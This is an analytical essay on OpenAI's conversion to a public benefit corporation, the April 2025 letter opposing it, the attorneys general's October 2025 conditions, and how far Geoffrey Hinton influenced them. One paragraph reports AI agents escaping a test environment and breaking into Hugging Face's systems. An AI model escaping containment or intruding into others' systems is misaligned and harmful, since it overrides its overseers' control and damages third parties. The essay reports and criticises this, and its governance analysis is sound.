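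OpenAI also pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were already PBCs, and that every significant competitor could offer conventional shares to investors and staff. Gandhi, speaking to Booth, compared this to a conservation charity asking to become a logging company because other logging companies exist. The analogy leaves out an important part of OpenAI's case. A conservation charity can protect forests without cutting down trees, but OpenAI's founders believed they had to build advanced AI to influence how it turned out, and the Charter says safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The signatories did not say how far OpenAI could fall behind before its nonprofit controlled a company that no longer mattered.

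The signatories anticipated the argument that an American company must build AGI before China does. If OpenAI believed this, they wrote, it could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. This fits the spirit of the stop-and-assist commitment.

Finally, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be richly funded. The signatories replied that the nonprofit's shares would only replace a valuable interest it already owned, and that OpenAI had put no price on the loss of control. They added that the nonprofit could already make grants, and had given away about $10.3 million in fiscal year 2020 and $2.6 million in 2023. Those modest sums also support OpenAI's case, because a right to distant profits pays for little charitable work today. Shares the nonprofit could sell would give it money sooner, but it did not have to give up control to receive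 them.

### OpenAI's legal defence and the 9 April petition

On 9 April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders sent Bonta a separate petition asking him to investigate OpenAI and sue. They argued that the nonprofit's board had already failed, because investors and staff had forced it to take Altman back in 2023. They wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to independent nonprofits. They based this on how California regulators had treated nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, when the regulators demanded that the value of the providers' charitable assets go to independent foundations. OpenAI set out its legal defence in its reply to the petition on 15 May.

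The petitioners therefore wanted to take the charity's wealth out of OpenAI's control, while Hinton and his fellow signatories wanted the charity to stay in charge of OpenAI.

OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its financial stakes in the business, that it had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, and that nobody had diverted those assets to private use. It said that the actions against health providers relied on a law specific to health facilities. It also denied planning to end nonprofit control. That was true by 15 May, but Obsolete pointed out that the petitioners had accurately described the plan as it stood when they wrote.

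This defence does not answer the signatories' main objection to the December plan, since a charity can keep the full value of its assets and still lose control of the company. OpenAI's lawyers cited Mozilla to show that charities can properly work through for-profit businesses. But Mozilla's nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser, so the example supports the signatories' case for keeping nonprofit control.

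### What the signatories asked for

The signatories urged Bonta and Jennings to get answers to 13 questions. They wanted to know what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring. They also asked which directors had conflicts of interest, who would own AGI, whether the public benefit corporation would recommit to the Charter, and who could take action if the company clearly harmed humanity.

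The signatories mainly asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and preserve the other safeguards. Russell told Booth that the nonprofit's power to shut down the company was an "off-switch" that OpenAI proposed to disable. That power is useful only if someone is willing to use it, and the signatories recognised that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. They therefore also wanted a board whose majority had no personal interest in the business, with the expertise, staff, budget and information to oversee a company worth $300 billion. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and suggested that they oversee the reforms themselves or appoint an independent body to do so.

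In a footnote, the signatories conceded that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had benefited from being a charity, and now wanted to drop that structure under the pressure it was supposed to withstand. Hinton had made much the same complaint in December about broken safety promises and tax benefits. The concession makes the signatories' case easier to defend, because they need not show that every for-profit laboratory is dangerous. It also narrows their case, since a company that never made such promises would owe the public less than OpenAI does, even if its technology were just as dangerous. Hinton's post of 28 April suggests a broader view. If AGI merits strong structures because it is dangerous, every company trying to build it needs them, whatever its founders promised.

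## What the attorneys general obtained, and how much can be traced to Hinton

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it did not say what kind of control would remain. Ten days later, it told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission.

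The letter's organisers thought this might be much less than the nonprofit already had. In a reply dated 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained that the nonprofit had been managing the company, while a controlling shareholder does little more than elect and sometimes dismiss directors. Even if the nonprofit dismissed a board for putting profit first, the replacements would have the same balancing duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. This goes a little too far, because the duty leaves directors a lot of discretion and the nonprofit could pick people inclined to be cautious, though nothing would oblige them to be.

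The organisers therefore asked the attorneys general to require the PBC's certificate of incorporation to put the mission and the Charter above every other interest. They also wanted the nonprofit to keep its old management powers or, failing that, an equally independent body to enforce that duty.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. California had signed a memorandum of understanding with it the day before, and Jennings announced that she would not object either. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her conditions, which largely match California's. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises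 at least tenfold within 15 years.

The Foundation controls the PBC's board through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice, the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell major assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

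Investors have some power over the directors too. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause in the PBC's certificate that lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to favour removal. That would be difficult, but investors had no such power when the nonprofit managed the company.

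The PBC's directors have the usual balancing duty for most decisions, but on "safety and security issues" they must consider only the mission, so they cannot consider the revenue from releasing a model early. The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides, so the directors might be allowed to consider profit when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law.

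That committee can halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and it has a contractual right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings.

The states kept the right to be informed and to go to court. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own rights, and must pay for any experts Bonta hires to review the proposal. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta cannot veto a proposed change, but he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a judge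 to stop it.

Jennings defended the result as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. In California, Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured charitable assets would serve their intended purpose. OpenAI repeated the defence it had given Bonta in May, that the change would get money to the nonprofit sooner and bring the company more investors.

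The organisers agreed that the outcome was "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, but still considered it contrary to the charitable mission. Almost any condition would have improved on that plan. The April letter asked the attorneys general to preserve OpenAI's existing safeguards, and by that standard the result is much more mixed.

| Safeguard in the April letter | Result | Relevant term |
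|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Weakened | Only for safety and security decisions (California memorandum, paragraph 8) |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Weakened | The Foundation's directors keep the full duty (paragraph 5); the PBC's directors have it only on safety and security (paragraph 8) |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Dropped | No clause keeps the caps; the Foundation has shares and a warrant instead |
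| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Kept | Required, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent (paragraph 15) |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Dropped | No clause reserves AGI; the Foundation gets access to the PBC's technology (paragraph 13) |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Unclear | The PBC must publish the Charter (paragraph 4), but its certificate does not contain the commitment |

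The organisers counted the last safeguard as kept, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the company's old operating agreement ranked the Charter's principles above profit, whereas California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use". A court might find it hard to order the PBC to stop competing with a rival on the basis of that wording.

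The loss of the profit caps is harder to judge. Press reports had put the nonprofit's earlier equity at about 2%, so the Foundation may well be richer with 26% if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company. But if AGI produces the enormous profits that the caps were meant for, the Foundation will get roughly a quarter, plus whatever the warrant yields, instead of everything above the caps. A tenfold rise from the October valuation of about $500 billion would make the company worth around $5 trillion, if it issued no more shares. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the old caps, so outsiders could not check whether the exchange was fair. The organisers also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed, which is awkward for a body that is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

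### The first year under the new terms

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026 and each run a company that is an OpenAI customer. Until September, Kolter was the only director who sat only on the Foundation's board. The states had given OpenAI a year to add a second, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. California's text calls for "at least one current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025. But Delaware's version omits that wording, and even OpenAI's critics accept that the appointment counts.

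The unsigned *OpenAI Report Card*, which marks the deal's first anniversary, is one such criticism. It links to a document stored with letters from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, so the coalition probably wrote the report card. It concludes that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The overlap between the boards supports this conclusion, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be judging themselves when the Foundation considers whether to replace it.

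The report card also gives reason to doubt the directors' independence. It cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. OpenAI had listed D'Angelo as an independent director in its letter to Bonta. His shareholding does not prove that he influenced the contract, but it illustrates why it matters that the PBC's board decides who is independent.

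The best evidence that the new arrangement can restrain the company is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. He did not say when, so the delays may have happened before the restructuring. Less reassuringly, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

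A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), around 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise the agents were its own. On 27 June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The organisers rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety decisions, but much weaker evidence that directors put profit first, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. The organisers found no sign that the committee had its own staff. According to the report card, Bonta's office is investigating the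 incident, so the state is at least using its powers.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filing for 2024, but this did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. The filing now matches the purpose in the certificate of incorporation, which has not included the word since at least April 2020. The report card's criticism that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is therefore less convincing, although the choice of wording is hardly encouraging.

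The Class N shares became controversial when OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of EyesOnOpenAI, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. They asked the federal securities regulator to pause the sale or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed what this could mean for investors. Not for Private Gain had the opposite worry, that the Foundation's powers might not survive the sale. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N shares, so it does not settle the matter. That board's overlap with the PBC's board is therefore a bigger weakness than the shares themselves. Selling the 26% stake would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

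The Foundation is now very rich on paper. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, up from about $14 million at the start of the year. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. These figures come from a new tax filing, which the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, adds that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those grants address part of the organisers' complaint about slow grantmaking, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of $167 billion. Private foundations must distribute about 5% a year, but that rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

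The law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared the leading AI companies in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) and concluded that they all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. If she is right, even a complete victory for the April letter would have changed little. Kolter's two delays are some evidence against such a sweeping conclusion, but it is hard to say how much they cost the company until OpenAI explains what caused them.

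### The evidence for Hinton's influence

California's memorandum and Delaware's announcement do not mention Hinton or the April letter. Jennings's office attributed the May change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. In its reply to the 9 April petition, OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided after "consultation with civic leaders" and discussions with both offices. It later used almost the same phrase for the people behind the petition. OpenAI also attacked Musk at length and quoted the former employees' brief, but never mentioned Hinton or the letter he had signed. This omission is weak evidence about the letter's influence, since OpenAI was responding to the petition and had little reason to mention its other critics.

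Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of OpenAI's plans. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted "the last year and a half", which puts its start around April 2024. Even if he was rounding up, both offices were almost certainly at work before Hinton's statement for Encode in December 2024.

OpenAI had also considered something like its final arrangement before the April letter. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. The nonprofit may therefore have kept control for reasons unrelated to safety. Musk's lawsuit added pressure, because in March the judge had offered an early trial over the restructuring. But in April, Bonta's office refused Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf.

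The case that the April letter affected the details is stronger. OpenAI's May announcement did not promise that the mission would come first in any class of decisions or that the PBC would adopt the Charter. The organisers had asked for both, and the attorneys general obtained the first in part and the second at least on paper. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded that November, Tyler Whitmer, a main author of the letter, described how the attorneys general had rejected the December plan and forced major concessions. Government lawyers could have thought of the same conditions, and Encode had raised the Charter months earlier. Still, the overlap between the organisers' requests and the concessions makes it plausible that their work helped.

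Hinton's own share of that is much harder to trace, because he had no known part in drafting the letter and did not sign the May reply. Without him, the letter would still have been signed by two Nobel laureates and several specialists in the relevant law. In their November statement, the organisers thanked all the signatories, the other campaigners and both attorneys general, but did not single him out.

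Hinton brought attention to the opposition, though more in December than in April. SiliconANGLE put "the 'godfather of AI'" in its headline about Encode's December brief, which might otherwise have drawn little notice. The Associated Press headline on the April letter led with "Ex-OpenAI workers". The two attorneys general are elected, so publicity could have made them more willing to resist a powerful company. But both were already investigating, and neither has said that Hinton's support affected a decision.

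Hinton's last known act in the dispute was the August 2025 letter asking OpenAI for transparency. Two months later, the attorneys general required the PBC to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, though nothing connects that condition to him either. The first report had not appeared by September 2026. Hinton does not seem to have commented publicly on the final terms, and he signed neither of the organisers' later assessments of them.
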